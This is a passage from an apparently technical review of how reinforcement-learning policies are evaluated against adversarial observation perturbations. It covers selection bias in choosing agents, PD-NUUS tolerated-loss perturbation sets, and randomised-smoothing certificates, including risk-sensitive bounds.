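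The way the researchers chose agents makes the results harder to interpret. They trained many agents per method, kept those with good nominal returns, and discarded any that did badly against 40 Robust SARSA attackers. They then ran the full test on the remaining agents and reported the one that did best under attack. The scores therefore describe the best agent found in a long search, and a designer who trains only one should expect lower scores. Using the same attackers to choose and score agents also favours agents that happen to resist those attackers. Testers could avoid this second bias by holding back some attackers for the final score.

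Running the full set of attackers takes about 1,382 CPU-hours per agent, so covering the five non-zero sizes in the example of A and B would take about 6,900. To reduce this, one could run the full search at two or three sizes, including one well past the perturbation budget, and reuse the most damaging hyperparameters to train attackers at the other sizes. Chen and colleagues chose breadth instead, running four attacks at four sizes on agents from four training runs per method.

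### Perturbation sets built from a tolerated loss

A sweep fixes the attack size and measures the loss of return. Chen and colleagues also do the reverse. The tester chooses a tolerable loss β, and their method, PD-NUUS, searches for the largest set of perturbations that keeps the loss within β. The set is a box around the true observation, with a separate limit for each sensor, and these limits change from state to state.

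Finding the largest such box exactly is intractable, because the attack changes which states the policy visits. Their approximation gives sensor i in state s the limit

$$r_i(s) = \frac{\kappa - |g_i(s)|}{M_i(s)}$$

Here g_i measures how quickly a small error in sensor i worsens the policy's choice of action, and M_i estimates how much faster the damage grows as the error gets larger. κ is the same for all sensors and states, and rises with β. With κ = 0.5, a sensor with g_i = 0.1 and M_i = 4 gets a limit of 0.1, while a more sensitive one with g_i = 0.3 and M_i = 10 gets 0.02. M_i also includes a penalty for large changes in the policy's behaviour, which stands in for the effect of visiting new states. Chen and colleagues set the weight of this penalty separately for each task and training method. Without this penalty, the losses far exceeded β.

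On HalfCheetah, an ordinary l-infinity budget of 0.10 reduced discounted return by between 1 and 254, depending on how the policy had been trained. With the tolerated loss β set to 20, the largest losses were between 4 and 20. Over all 48 combinations of task, training method and tolerance, the loss stayed within β in 37 and within 1.25β in 41. The worst failures far exceeded β, such as a loss of 128 for the ATLA agents on Hopper when β was 40. In other cases the loss was far below β, which suggests that the box could have been larger or that the attacks were too weak.

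The tolerance is also less strict than it looks, because it applies to discounted return. With a discount of 0.99, a robot that earns 3 per step for 1,000 steps has a discounted return of about 300. If it falls after 200 steps, it loses only about 40 in discounted return, but its total reward drops from 3,000 to 600. Something similar happened to the SA-PPO agents on Hopper. At β = 40, their largest discounted loss was 31, within the tolerance, but PA-AD cut their total reward from 3,203 to 1,198.

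PD-NUUS is most useful for finding which sensors need protection and in which states. It is less suited to ranking policies by their return, because each policy faces a different set of perturbations.

### Certificates by randomised smoothing

Attacks can give only an upper limit on the worst-case return, so a lower limit requires a certificate. Randomised smoothing can provide one without analysing the network. It adds fresh Gaussian noise to every observation before the policy acts, and the policy together with this noise is called the smoothed policy.

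If the noise has a standard deviation of σ, the policy receives readings spread around the true observation. An attacker who shifts the observation by δ only moves the centre of that spread. The total variation distance between the two distributions is

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{2\sigma}\right) - 1$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, build on an earlier proof that extends this reasoning to a whole episode. The size of δ is then the l2 size of all the episode's perturbations together, and for the purpose of the bound the attacker may as well spend the whole budget on the first observation.

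The expected return can fall by at most this distance multiplied by the range of possible returns. For example, suppose returns lie between 0 and 500, σ is 0.2, and the smoothed policy averages 450 without attack.

| Total budget for the episode | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0 | 0.197 | 0.383 | 0.683 | 0.954 |
| Guaranteed average return | 450 | 351 | 259 | 109 | 0 |

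This certificate covers every attack within its budget and doesn't depend on the budget used in training, so a certificate at a radius larger than the training budget is evidence about behaviour outside the training range. But it applies only to the smoothed policy. The tester also has to estimate the average of 450 from sample episodes, so the guarantee holds with a stated confidence, often 99%.

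The radius can also be misleading because it applies to the whole episode. Suppose an episode has 500 steps and four sensor readings per step. An attack that shifts every reading by 0.05 has a total l2 size of 0.05 × √2,000, or about 2.24. A certificate with a radius of 0.2 doesn't cover that attack, even though 0.2 is four times the shift in each reading.

A certificate can fall at a larger radius even if the policy performs just as well there. In this simple version, every policy that averages 450 under noise gets the same guarantees, whether its true profile looks like A's or B's. Methods that use more information about the returns give tighter bounds, but Croce and colleagues note that certificates often underestimate robustness significantly.

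For the same smoothed policy and attack budget, the true worst-case return lies between the certificate and the lowest return under attack. One policy's certificate is not comparable with another's test result. Guesmi and Shafique list DRIFT's accuracy under attack (65.1% at an l2 radius of 0.5) in the same table as a smoothed classifier's certified accuracy (56.0%), and warn that the two are not equivalent. A stronger attack could lower DRIFT's accuracy, but no attack within the radius can push the smoothed classifier's accuracy below 56.0%, apart from sampling error.

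A guarantee on the average return can also hide rare disasters. Li, Panda and Xiang therefore certify a risk-sensitive score:

$$\frac{1}{b}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{bX}\big], \qquad b < 0$$

where X is the return and a more negative b gives bad episodes more weight. A policy that scores 100 in 90% of episodes and 0 in the rest has an average of 90. Its risk-sensitive score is about 75 at b = −0.02 and 45 at b = −0.05. A policy that always scores 80 has a score of 80 at any b.

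They also varied b during training and compared the resulting certificates on a simulated moon landing, a pole-balancing task and a machine-repair problem. Moderate risk aversion in training generally raised the certified bounds, even when the certificate was for the ordinary average, and more so at larger budgets. Too much risk aversion lowered the bounds again. The repair problem suggests that risk aversion helps because the policy repairs the machine when it is less worn, so a false reading is less likely to delay the repair until the machine fails. A policy that is too cautious makes many unnecessary repairs.

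The gains at the largest budgets may have a different cause. In the moon landing, σ was 0.05 and the budgets went up to 1. At a budget of 0.3, the total variation distance is 0.997, so beyond that the certificate can guarantee little more than the policy's return in its worst attack-free episodes. Risk-averse training is designed to improve those episodes, so it could raise the bound without making the policy more resistant to false readings.
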